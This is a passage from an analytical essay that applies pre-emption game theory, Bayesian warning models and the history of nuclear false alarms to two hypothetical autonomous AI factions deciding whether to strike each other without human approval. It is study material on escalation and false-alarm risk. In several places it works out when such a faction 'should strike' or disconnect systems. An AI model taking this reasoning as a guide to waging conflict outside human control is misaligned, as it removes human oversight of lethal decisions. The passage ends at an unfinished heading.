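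Real checks also vary in how long they take. *On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs and Action Cancellation* (Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz, 2025) studies an observer who can set a time limit for each check and abandon it if it overruns, getting no reading from it. A could use such limits to stop one slow query from taking up all of its decision time. Conditions can also change during a crisis. *Under Pressure* (Camboni and Durandard, 2024) develops a general method for cases in which the time pressure or the speed of learning shifts abruptly, as might happen if B cut one of A's data links.

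### Rivals who fear being second

In the calculations above, B's behaviour was fixed. If B is also deciding whether to strike, each side has to allow for an attack while it is still checking. Economists study this trade-off in pre-emption games, in which players gain by waiting but lose if someone else moves first.

*Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) considers firms that may invest in the same project. The project is either good or bad, and only the first firm to invest earns anything from it. Each firm runs tests that can expose a bad project but can never prove a good one, so its confidence grows as long as no test fails. In one example, two firms start out 50% confident that the project is good. Investing costs 0.7 and pays 1 if the project is good, so a firm expects to break even when it is 70% confident.

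Both firms would earn more on average if they agreed to wait beyond that point. If all failed tests are public and future income loses 10% of its value per period (an assumed rate), a planner who controlled both firms would wait until confidence reached about 98%, but the competing firms invest at 70%. If either planned to wait for more certainty, the other could invest just before it and take the whole prize. This competition eliminates the benefit of waiting, so both firms expect to earn nothing.

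If A and B behaved like these firms, they would strike as soon as they reached the strike threshold, even though both would prefer to keep checking. Competition does not make the firms act below the break-even point, but the analogy is probably too optimistic about AI factions. A faction that comes second may lose its data centre, whereas a firm loses only the prize. B also becomes more likely to attack if it fears an attack by A, while the quality of the firms' project does not depend on what they fear.

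Competitors act less hastily when coming second does them less harm. If the slower firm still receives 0.2 from a good project, the confidence needed before investing rises from 70% to 87.5%. Assured retaliation could have a similar effect on A and B, since the side hit first would still have something left to bargain or fight with.

Sharing evidence is a less reliable remedy. When failed tests are public, the firms learn faster but also invest sooner, and these effects cancel out exactly between equal firms competing for a single prize. When failures are private, each firm suspects that a rival that has not yet invested may have found a failure, so both wait longer. *Experimentation, Learning, and Preemption* (Ozdenoren, Hoppe-Wewetzer and Katsenos) also finds that competition leads to less experimentation before someone acts, though in its model sharing results can lead to more experimentation.

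The loss can be severe in a related model from *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2013), in which a scientist decides how long to develop an idea before publishing it, when a rival may have the same idea. Charles Darwin faced this choice in 1858, when he learned that Alfred Russel Wallace had reached a similar theory, and chose to publish a short sketch instead of a full account. In the model, a scientist should publish once the idea's value is growing, in percentage terms, no faster than the rate at which the rival is likely to publish. In one example, the value of an idea grows by 5% a year, future rewards lose 10% of their value a year, and each scientist takes a year on average to have the idea. A scientist with no rival should wait 13.86 years. With a rival, the wait falls to 0.93 years, and the expected payoff falls to 9.1% of what a scientist working alone would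 get.

The model can also separate the effects of faster rivals from those of faster checking. If every rate in it became 1,000 times faster, the wait would fall from 0.93 years to about 8 hours, but the scientist would publish an equally developed idea. If only the rival became 1,000 times faster, the wait would be about 8 or 9 hours, but the idea would have made only about a thousandth of the progress. For A and B, this suggests that short waits are dangerous mainly when B's ability to strike speeds up more than A's ability to check.

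### Precautions cheaper than a strike

A faction may have responses that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as disconnecting its power controls from the network for ten minutes. Suppose this loses A 0.2 if B is not attacking and saves it 20 if B is. The formula for the strike threshold then gives about 1% for disconnecting. A should disconnect the controls on a suspicion far too weak to justify a strike, as long as B would not mistake the precaution for preparation to attack.

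*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) applies the same reasoning to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Its model estimates where Japan's aircraft carriers might be and calculates whether an analyst should raise an alert now or wait for another signal. It treats a successful surprise attack on Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, as 100,000 times as bad as an alert there. Under the model, the analyst raises the alert for Oahu on 2 December, even though Manila Bay in the Philippines is rated a much more likely target. As late as 6 December, the estimated chance of an attack on Oahu within seven days is only 2.5%.

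The evidence in this case was the carriers' radio silence. American stations last picked up signals they attributed to the carriers on 26 November, and naval intelligence concluded that the ships were still in home waters. Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that silence was 80% likely if the carriers were at home or on the open ocean, 50% likely near a target, and 20% likely near the Japanese-held islands of the central Pacific, where radio traffic was usually heavy. Ten days of silence therefore made an attack on nearby Manila Bay steadily less likely, and a fleet on its way to Hawaii more likely.

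The radio silence and the American reports are historical, but the two researchers chose the loss values themselves and say there is hardly any evidence of what values the American commanders held. Their model also assumes that an attack will come eventually, so an alert can be early but never false. A could not assume that B would eventually attack.

### Where the calculation can mislead

#### Readings that share an error

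The example with A's sensors assumed independent errors. Suppose instead that two sensors share a power supply, and that when one gives a false positive, the other does too 60% of the time. The chance that both give a false positive is then 12% instead of 4%. In a crisis with a prior of 20%, two positive readings raise the probability to only 57%. If A still assumes the errors are independent, it will calculate 80% and may strike when it should hold.

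Blum and Paté-Cornell treat sources that depend on each other as a single source. As new reports come in, they update their trust in each source and reweigh its earlier reports. Reweighing requires much more computation, but a faction with a large computing budget could probably manage it.

Such a faction might be prone to a different mistake, counting its copies' judgments as independent evidence. If A had 1,000 copies of itself examine the same sensor log and all of them concluded that B was attacking, this mistake would make A practically certain of an attack. But the copies share the same data and probably the same weaknesses, so their agreement might be worth little more than one reading.

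#### Signals planted on purpose

A third faction, C, may want A and B to fight, and could imitate the start of an attack by B. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* lists attacks inspired by mischief as a danger alongside accidents and false alarms, and recommends a force that can survive an attack as protection. Suppose C imitates an attack perfectly in one out of every ten cases in which B is not attacking. A's sensor readings can then multiply the odds of a real attack by at most 10, however many sensors A has. The probability of an attack could rise from 1% to at most 9%, or from 20% to at most 71%, and A should never strike on those readings alone. If A did not account for C, two convincing forgeries in a crisis would bring it to its strike threshold.

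Collecting more readings tends to average out random errors but not a good forgery. To detect one, A would need a source that C could not tamper with. B could also plant signals, for example by setting off harmless alarms until A learned to ignore them.

#### Priors without a track record

In the sensor example, overstating the prior odds fourfold has the same effect as inventing one positive reading. The prior also mattered in the Pearl Harbor model, which gave a 71% chance of an attack on Manila Bay by 11 December, but 16% when Blum and Paté-Cornell started with all targets and degrees of urgency equally likely.

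A would have no record of past attacks on which to base a prior. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* describes the same difficulty in nuclear warning, where limited evidence can make the probabilities "fuzzy". B's likelihood of attacking also depends on how likely B thinks A is to attack. Ellsberg suggested that this feedback matters most when both sides have low thresholds for attacking.

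One alternative is to choose the action whose worst possible regret is smallest. Regret means how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been. With *L* at 80 and *G* at 20, A could regret a strike by as much as 80 but could regret holding by at most 20, so with no evidence and no prior it should hold. With a disarming first strike and *G* at 320, A should strike under the same rule. *How to sample and when to stop sampling* (2022) extends the approach to decisions between two treatments in which gathering more evidence uses resources. The observer stops once the average difference between the treatments, multiplied by the number of observations, passes a fixed limit. The method needs no prior, but it still requires an estimate of the loss from each mistake.

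#### Losses too large to price

A may not be able to put a finite value on each outcome. If it treats its own destruction as an infinite loss, *G* is infinite, the threshold is zero, and any suspicion justifies a strike. If it treats an unprovoked war as infinitely bad, *L* is infinite, the threshold is 100%, and it should never strike. If it treats both as infinite, the formula gives no answer. Large finite losses cause a milder form of the problem, since A may know that both outcomes would be terrible without knowing whether one is twice or ten times as bad. The threshold is 67% if *L* is twice *G* and 91% if *L* is ten times *G*.

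Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) proposed calculating the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that a malfunction would leave the country unable to respond, for nuclear policies ranging from launching on warning to launching only after impact. Decision-makers can use these probabilities to see how much of one risk a policy accepts to reduce the other, even when nobody can assign a value to either outcome. A faction would still have to decide how much of each risk to accept, and deciding during the crisis would use up part of its decision time.

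## Launch on warning without human approval

Nuclear-armed states have had to decide how much evidence of an attack justifies launching their own missiles, and their procedures involve people at every step. A and B would have to follow the same kind of procedure without people. Records of real false alarms show some of what people contributed to the states' procedures.

### From the first signal to the last moment

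Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, drew up a timeline of the American procedure of the 1980s. At its centre is the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that judges whether a missile attack is under way. For a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive, the steps are:

1. Within about two minutes of the launch, satellites detect the heat of the rocket's engine, and ground stations estimate where the missile started and which way it is heading.
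2. Half a minute later, computers label the launch a threat or no threat. Duty officers at four command posts hold a missile display conference, a call in which they check whether the data are sound.
3. Between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after the launch, a ground radar picks up the missile itself.
4. If the threat still looks real, a threat assessment conference brings in senior commanders, who start to protect their forces, for example by preparing bombers for take-off.
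5. NORAD's commander reports high or low confidence in the warning, and a missile attack conference brings in the president.
6. About three minutes before impact, the president reaches the last moment at which a launch order could still take effect.

The radar matters because it relies on different physics from the satellites. Sunlight reflected off a cloud can look like a rocket's heat to a satellite, but it does not show up on radar as a moving object.

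In Marsh's timeline, the president has between 17.5 and 20.5 minutes to decide, depending on how soon radar confirms the launch. A missile from a submarine near the coast arrives in about 12 minutes, which leaves the president at most 2.5 minutes and possibly none. Marsh also suspected that carrying out the order would take six minutes instead of three because of shock, confusion and denial among crews who had only ever practised it.

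Few alarms led to higher-level conferences. From 1977 to 1983, NORAD held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year to evaluate possible threats, in addition to 1,000 to 4,000 routine ones. It held either two threat assessment conferences or none in each of those years. As of 2013, Barrett and colleagues knew of no missile attack conference in the United States.

### Three launch postures

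A country that believes it is under attack can respond at three points. Under launch on warning, it launches before the attack lands, on evidence from one family of sensors. Under launch under attack, it also launches before the attack lands, but only after two independent families of sensors confirm the warning. A country that rides out an attack absorbs it before deciding whether to retaliate. Writers use these terms loosely, and some treat the first two as the same thing, but the difference in evidence matters a great deal.

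The times below are estimates for the United States from Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), which took them from an earlier model. The most likely value comes first, with the range in brackets.

| Posture | Evidence needed | Minutes to decide, land-based missile | Minutes to decide, submarine missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | One family of sensors | 20 (15 to 25.5) | 3 (0 to 5.5) |
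| Launch under attack | Two families of sensors | 15 (8 to 22.5) | 0 (0 to 2.5) |
| Riding out | The attack itself | No limit from the missile's flight | No limit from the missile's flight |

Waiting for a second sensor to confirm an attack takes about five minutes. That leaves about 15 minutes for a decision when the missile is launched from land, but none when it is launched from a submarine. For Russia, the most likely decision time against a submarine missile is zero whether or not it waits for the second sensor. Riding out the attack before responding removes the deadline, but this is viable only for a country that is assured of being able to retaliate afterward.

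If the warning is false, the country that launches has started the war, even though its leaders think they are retaliating. Launching on warning is therefore justified only if the warning raises the probability of a real attack above the strike threshold.

Barrett and colleagues assume a lower standard of evidence in a crisis, which has some basis in practice. According to the analyst Bruce Blair, whom they quote, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about Soviet intentions, and any two of these were enough for high confidence. In a crisis the intelligence would already point towards an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce high confidence.

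NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable its sensors. In a crisis, it was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. As with A's missing readings, this is reasonable only if sensors fail more often during real attacks than at other times, which they might if B began by disabling A's sensors.

### Alarms that outlast the time available

An alarm becomes dangerous if it is still unexplained when the last moment for a response arrives. Suppose a side needs a time τ on average to resolve an alarm and has a time *T* available. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution, an alarm that has been open for ten minutes is as likely to be resolved in the next minute as a new one. The share of alarms still open at the deadline is then

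*share unresolved = exp(−T/τ)*

The table uses illustrative numbers to apply the formula to a crisis with 150 independent false alarms. For comparison, NORAD held 149 missile display conferences on possible threats in all of 1980.

| Time available (*T*) | Average time to resolve (τ) | Share unresolved | Chance that at least one of 150 stays unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.005% | 0.7% |
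| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.7% | 64% |
| 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.6 seconds | 0.12 seconds | 0.7% | 64% |

Halving the time from 20 minutes to 10 raises the risk about ninetyfold. In the last row, both the attack and the checking are 1,000 times faster than in the second row, but the risk is the same. The risk depends only on the ratio of *T* to τ, so the formula supports neither the hasty-attack hypothesis nor the room-to-check hypothesis. If attacks became 1,000 times faster and checking only 500 times faster, A would face the same risk as in the third row, with about 12 alarms unresolved.

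Faster systems might also produce more alarms, because more happens on their networks in a given time. To keep the chance of leaving any alarm unresolved below 1%, a side with 150 alarms needs a decision time of about 10 times its average resolution time, and a side with 150,000 alarms needs about 17 times. A thousandfold increase in alarms therefore requires less than twice as much time, provided that the alarms are independent and A can work on all of them at once.

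The exponential distribution is the weakest part of the model. Barrett and colleagues, who use it, list it among the assumptions that rest more on mathematical reasoning than on data. Suppose 99% of alarms take an average of two minutes to resolve, but the other 1% average an hour because they depend on something slow, such as a rival working out whether its own agents are responsible. The chance that at least one of 150 alarms is still open after 20 minutes then rises from under 1% to about 66%. Faster thinking by A would do little to resolve these slow alarms sooner.

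### Estimates of accidental nuclear war

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, combined a model of the warning and launch sequence with NORAD's data on false alarms. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless they adopted launch on warning. They also saw evidence that both superpowers expected a serious crisis to force them into this posture. Under it, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all long crises.

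Such estimates depend heavily on the type of missile an alarm appears to show. NORAD's 1983 alarm rate implies about 21 possible threats in a 30-day crisis, and Barrett and colleagues give 3.5 minutes as the most likely value for the average time to resolve one. With these figures, if every alarm resembled a land-based missile, the United States would have 20 minutes to resolve each one and about a 6% chance of failing to resolve at least one in time. If they all resembled submarine-launched missiles, it would have about three minutes for each and would fail to resolve about eight in time.

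#### Marsh's objection

Marsh had already objected to an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey, in which retaliation followed automatically once an alarm had lasted too long. She made the same complaint about Bernard Bereanu's work, which treated the American and Soviet warning and launch systems as a single machine in which one false alarm would set off everything else in turn. She wrote that the computers that processed warnings were entirely separate from those that controlled launches, and that people judged the data at every step. Sennott and Crissey had also counted every missile display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, although nearly all of them ended without going further.

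Her own estimate starts from the six threat assessment conferences of 1977 to 1983, which she rounded to one false alarm a year. Under launch on warning, this gives an expected wait of at least one year before an accidental war. The figure is a minimum because a false alarm would start a war only if it lasted long enough to persuade the president to act on low-confidence evidence.

Under a launch-under-attack policy, a mistaken launch would require two separate false alarms to overlap for at least the three minutes that a launch takes. For land-based missiles, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. If alarms arrive at random once a year, the probability of that is about 27 in 525,600, the number of minutes in a year, or roughly 1 in 19,467. The expected wait is therefore at least 19,467 years. Marsh thought it would be longer, since the two alarms would also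 have to come from different families of sensors and show the same launch and impact locations.

The figure for launch under attack greatly understates the risk if a single cause can mislead both families of sensors. If this happened in one false alarm in a hundred, the expected wait would fall to about 100 years. One of Marsh's six cases was roughly of this kind. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the US Senate, list a conference on 15 March 1980, after a Soviet submarine exercise in which one of four missiles seemed to have an unusual path. The missiles were real, so any working sensor within range could have confirmed them. A second sensor guards against faults in the first, but it can distinguish a test from an attack only if it shows where the missile is going.

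Marsh also wrote that no false alarm had occurred since 1980, after NORAD improved its procedures. The US government's audit office, the GAO, told Congress in 1985 that the system was still reporting false events.

#### The later risk model

Barrett and colleagues modelled the annual risk that the United States or Russia would launch by mistake. They simulated random false alarms at the rates of 1977 to 1983 and assumed that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis most likely arises once in 50 years and lasts 13 to 30 days. If leaders might believe a false alarm even in calm times, the average estimate was 2% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If they would believe one only in a crisis, the average was 1%. Crises lasting a few weeks every few decades therefore accounted for about half the total risk.

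The range is wide because some inputs are little more than guesses. Nobody knows how likely a leader is to launch after a serious false alarm. For calm times, the model uses the single case of 1995, described below, in which a leader did not launch, and this gives an average launch probability of one third. For crises there was no case, so the model treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The 37 years without a war up to 2012 do not narrow the range much, since they are statistically compatible with a risk of up to 8% a year.

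#### If launch is automatic

The assumption that Marsh rejected would be true of an AI faction whose software launched whenever an alarm reached a set level. In Barrett and colleagues' model, making launch automatic instead of leaving the decision to leaders would triple the risk in calm times and double it in a crisis, raising the average from 2% to roughly 5% a year. Based on NORAD's record, software that launched one stage earlier, at the threat assessment conference, would have done so six times from 1977 to 1983.

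A faction can remove humans from the launch decision without making launch automatic after every warning. Its software could treat an unresolved alarm as uncertain evidence and hold fire if the probability of attack was below its strike threshold. Whether the software would have handled past false alarms as well as people did depends on how those people recognised them as false.

### The false alarms of 1979 to 1995

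On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon tracked an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, was on the resulting conference call. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he later told his superior that the call had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes left.

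#### November 1979

On 9 November, a simulated Soviet attack from a test appeared on live displays at NORAD and other command posts. According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), officers at the other posts noticed within a minute that the displays showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, while the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. In less than six minutes, a threat assessment conference had judged the attack false.

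Ten fighters took off in the meantime, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not on board. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had received orders to raise their alert level.

In a well-known story, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to wake the president when he learned that an attack warning was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the incident to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980. The story also rests on later recollection, so it is weak evidence of how close either alarm came to a launch.

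#### June 1980

On 3 June 1980, displays at the Strategic Air Command showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles, then 200. Within two minutes, its bomber crews had orders to board their aircraft and start the engines. Its displays later showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's showed 220 that had supposedly already landed. The cause was a faulty computer component that randomly put the digit 2 into messages that should have contained only zeros.

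According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. But the alert still lasted about half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. This triggered the procedure for launching the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

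Three days later it happened again. Engineers had installed a program to catch the error, but the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) reports that the program did not work. The bomber crews started their engines a second time, and the alert lasted 17 minutes.

#### September 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the satellite system reported one American missile, followed by four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a tense period in which the United States was openly preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Soviet forces had also shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks before the alarm.

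Petrov decided that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, he later explained that the United States would have started a war with enough missiles to cripple the Soviet Union, not with five. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. Accounts differ on whether he withheld the warning or reported it to his superiors as false. Either way, the decision to launch was not his, so nobody can be sure that a different report would have led to war.

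#### January 1995

On 25 January 1995, a large research rocket launched off the coast of Norway looked to Russian radar operators like the start of an American attack, possibly a missile from a submarine. President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had activated the mobile system he could use to order a launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of no other case in which warning of an attack had led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. As in March 1980, the rocket was real but people misinterpreted it.

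### What people contributed

People helped in several ways, and software could replace some of them more easily than others.

Comparing the alarming display with raw reports from satellites and radars gave officers the clearest help in 1979 and 1980, because the reports showed nothing to support it. Software could make this comparison in a fraction of a second, and would do it every time. NORAD automated part of it after June 1980 by adding programs that checked whether each outgoing message matched the data used to produce it. The failure on 6 June shows the limit of such programs, since engineers wrote the check to catch a fault they had already seen. The comparison would also help A only if its sources did not share errors.

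Petrov's argument about the five missiles drew on outside knowledge, because nothing in the satellite data showed how many missiles an attacker would use. An AI system that could reason broadly might well produce the same argument, though a simple alarm program could not. But the system would struggle to find a premise to reason from. Petrov knew what Soviet planners expected of an American first strike, and it was well understood that disarming an enemy with thousands of warheads would take a large attack. Nobody knows how a war between AI factions would open. Five odd commands in A's power controls might be a software fault, or they might be all that B needed for its attack.

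Procedures involving people are slow, and the delay gave people time to discover errors. Marsh called the extra time a possible "blessing in disguise", because if a conference is still going after the missile should have landed, there is almost certainly no attack. A faction could build in its own delay, and a one-second pause might be as effective against a false alarm as a ten-minute one. But the faction would need to survive the pause if the attack was real. In the known cases, people delayed partly because they could not act faster, whereas faction A would have to choose to wait each time.

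A person's refusal to launch is harder to reproduce in an automated system. Petrov later said that he had gone against standard procedure, and Yeltsin could have launched but did not. Marsh expected that any president with peaceful intentions would wait for a second sensor, even at the risk of waiting too long. She also saw this reluctance as a danger, because a hesitant president might lose the chance to respond to a real attack.

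Designers could make a machine as reluctant to strike as a person by raising its strike threshold, but a high threshold is still part of the procedure. A person can also decide that the procedure itself is wrong, perhaps out of fear of what a nuclear war would do. Advanced AI systems can decline instructions too. But having a second copy of a system review the first copy's decision adds little if both have the same weaknesses, whereas Petrov's superiors might have judged the alarm differently from him, for better or worse.

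### The case that machines would err less

People also caused or prolonged several of these alarms. In 1979 someone connected a test to a live warning system. In June 1980 officers kept an alert going long after they had stopped believing in it, and on 6 June they sent crews to their aircraft again although they knew the system had just given a false warning of attack. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. An automated system need not be prone to panic or become less responsive after repeated alarms.

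Removing people from the launch process could also leave more time to check a warning. In Marsh's timeline for a submarine missile, radar confirms the launch with at best 6.5 minutes left, but the conferences and the launch order leave the president only 2.5 minutes. Much of the remaining time goes to encoding, decoding and authenticating orders, and to having enough people present to unlock the missiles. A faction that could do all this in seconds would have nearly 6.5 minutes to examine the evidence, minus the time the missiles physically need to launch. Even if the radar took the maximum 9.5 minutes, the faction would have about 2.5 minutes, while the president would have none.

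But those slow steps are also safeguards, and a faction that removed them would rely entirely on its judgment of the warning. The argument for machines is strongest for errors like those of June 1980, when the data contained the right answer and people were slow to act on it. In March 1980 and January 1995, the sensor data about the rocket was correct and the difficulty was judging the intent behind the launch, which is the kind of case where the argument is weakest.

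Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the officers, who had recognised stray data as false, could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. Software faces the same problem. Checklists help under pressure, but the senators doubted that anyone could write one for every scenario. B could exploit this by sending A a burst of obviously false data just before striking. An AI system that reasoned about each case might do better than a checklist, but no one has tested one in a real nuclear or cyber crisis of this kind.

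### Close calls as a selected sample

Brown told Carter that human safeguards left "no chance" of an irreversible action based on ambiguous computer data. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought such confidence was misplaced, according to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism. He argued that if the false alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis, officials might have been jumpier and might have launched bombers or done something worse.

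The record of false alarms cannot show how reliably human judgment prevents mistaken launches, because everyone who studies it lives in a world where no false alarm led to nuclear war. If people had a one-in-ten chance of launching by mistake in each serious alarm, most possible histories would still contain several alarms that ended safely, and analysts in those histories would have the same reasons to praise human judgment. Governments also choose what to release. NORAD stopped publishing its false-alarm rates in the mid-1980s, so the number of alarms since then is unknown.

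The sample is also smaller than it looks, because only one of the alarms described here, in 1995, is known to have reached a leader who considered launching. One decision not to launch is compatible with a launch probability as high as 95%, by the statistical test that Barrett and colleagues applied to the years without war. There are no comparable decisions by AI systems that control their own weapons.

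## How two automated systems escalate each other

The false alarms of 1979 to 1995 ended when the side that had misread a signal realized its mistake. If that side had already acted, its rival would have had a real action to respond to, and the first side would then have had to react to that response. If software made the decisions on both sides, the exchange could continue without anyone checking what started it.

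### One false alarm in Bereanu's loop

The model by Bernard Bereanu that Marsh criticised for leaving out human judgment has four parts, a warning system and a launch system for each nuclear power, and each part automatically triggers the next. If A and B worked this way, one false alarm would lead to the following steps:

1. A fault makes A's warning system report an attack by B.
2. The report triggers A's launch system, and A attacks B.
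3. B's warning system detects A's attack.
4. The detection triggers B's launch system, and B attacks A.
5. A's warning system detects B's attack, which seems to confirm the original alarm.

Only the warning in step 1 is false, so checking the evidence can prevent the war only before step 2. After that, A really is attacking, and better sensors only make B more certain of it.

Bereanu (1983) concluded in *Self-Activation of the World Nuclear Weapons System* that two rival arsenals in an arms race turn into a single stockpile that can set itself off at random. Under some conditions, the probability that this eventually happens is 1. Faster weapons, or weapons closer to their targets, can greatly increase the risk.

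War can have a long-run probability of 1 and still be far off. If the chance of self-activation stayed at 1% a year, the chance that it had happened would be 63% after 100 years and would keep rising towards 100%. In a model of this kind, war is certain in the long run only if the risk does not fall fast enough. If the annual chance started at 1% and halved every year, for example, the total chance would never exceed 2%.

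Bereanu also assumed that computers would take over more and more of the decisions. In a conflict between A and B, computers would make every decision, but the loop would still break at step 2 if A's software held fire below its strike threshold.

#### Mistaking a reaction for evidence

The same loop can occur with precautions instead of launches. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how one side's reaction to a false alarm could lead the other to take its own measures, which would then seem to confirm the alarm.

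A faction weighs evidence wrongly if it overlooks its own effect on its rival. Suppose B mobilises 80% of the time when it is about to attack and 20% of the time when it is not. Seeing B mobilise should then quadruple A's estimate of the odds that B will attack. But if A has just raised its own alert, B might mobilise out of fear 80% of the time whether or not it had planned to attack, and its mobilisation would not be evidence of a planned attack. If A was 50% sure of an attack and ignored this, it would wrongly become 80% sure.

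Bracken recounts in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* that in November 1956, during the Suez crisis, the American military headquarters in Europe heard that unidentified jets were over Turkey and that the Turkish air force had gone on alert. The radar had actually picked up a flock of swans. The Turkish alert was real, but it was a reaction to the swans, so it was not further evidence of an attack.

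That night there were also reports of 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. In fact, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. Because the reports arrived together, they looked connected. An American general reportedly feared that they might set off NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

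### When responses grow and when they die out

Bereanu's loop has only one kind of response, a launch. A and B could respond in smaller ways, for example by blocking some of each other's traffic or disabling a few machines. Suppose each response is *k* times as large as the last. After *n* further responses, the size is

*size = first response × kⁿ*

If each response is *k* times the size of the one before, escalation grows when *k* is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. With *k* at 1.2, a thousandfold escalation takes 38 responses, which is 38 days at one response a day or 3.8 seconds at ten a second. With *k* at 0.8, the 38th response would be about one five-thousandth of the original size.

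The two sides may react with different strength. If B always answers with 1.5 times what A did, and A answers with 0.6 times what B did, the conflict shrinks by 10% each full round and eventually dies out. A can therefore stop the escalation alone, as long as it can tolerate repeatedly responding with less than it receives.

The growth comes from *k*, which is the same at one response a day as at ten a second. But speed removes the chance for anyone outside the exchange to correct it. At one response a day, a mediator who needed a day to step in would find the conflict at 1.2 times its original size. At ten a second, a mediator who needed only five seconds would find it at about 9,100 times its original size.

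Human conflicts have sometimes needed outside help to end. The Forge, an Australian military publication, describes an exchange in February 2018 that began when Israel shot down an Iranian drone sent from Syria. Israel then struck the drone's base, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli jet, and Israel hit air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange ended after Russia intervened. In 2019, President Trump ordered a strike on Iran for shooting down an American drone, but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. The United States launched cyber-attacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries instead. Russia could intervene and Trump could cancel the strike because people had minutes or hours between one step and the next.

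#### The strength of each response can change

What a side loses can affect how strongly it responds. In war games run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg and described in The Forge, military players retaliated less when they lost a drone than when they lost a crewed aircraft. All of an AI faction's equipment is uncrewed, so it might respond mildly to most losses. It might respond more strongly to losing the data centre that runs it, because that would be more like losing the crew.

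Responses can also grow stronger as a crisis gets worse. In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. According to Bracken, the United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and moved some of the aircraft, partly to show the Soviets that it had noticed. Soviet satellites or other sensors apparently detected this, and the submarines soon withdrew. The two countries' warning systems and forces had reacted to each other in a loop that died out.

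Bracken argued that the same systems could behave differently at a high level of alert, because going on alert removes checks that normally hold forces back. His example is 1914, when each mobilisation order prompted others and nothing worked to reverse them. In the formula, *k* might be 0.8 for small incidents, which would always die out, and 1.2 for incidents above a certain size, which would grow. A long record of harmless incidents between A and B would therefore be weak evidence that a serious one would also die out.

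### Responding to old information

Out-of-date information can also make a faction overreact, even if escalation isn't its goal. In the same way, people get scalded when a shower's hot water is slow to arrive and they keep turning up the heat.

Suppose B disables 100 of A's machines, and A aims to disable exactly 100 of B's in return. At each step, A uses its latest damage report to work out how many machines it still has to disable, then disables half that number. If the reports are current, A disables 50 machines, then 25, then about 12, and the total approaches 100.

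If the reports are three steps old, A disables 50 machines in each of the first four steps, because each report still shows 100 left to hit. A disables 25 more before a report shows that it has disabled enough. By then B has lost 225 machines, 125 more than the 100 it disabled. If B retaliates for those 125 in the same way, it will disable 156 too many. The table shows how the age of the reports changes the result.

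| Age of damage reports | Machines A disables in return for 100 | Excess over 100 | Effective *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 step | 125 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 2 steps | 175 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 3 steps | 225 | 125 | 1.25 |
| 4 steps | 275 | 175 | 1.75 |

Both factions want only to get even, but with reports three or more steps old the conflict grows without limit.

Here, acting faster can cause escalation. Suppose damage reports take 0.3 seconds to arrive. A faction that acts once a second always has current reports, while one that acts ten times a second uses reports that are three steps old. If the reports sped up as much as the attacks, *k* would not change. In this example, A could avoid the error by counting the strikes it had already sent, but only if it knew how many had worked. It could also wait for each report before acting again, but it would then lose its extra speed.

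### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

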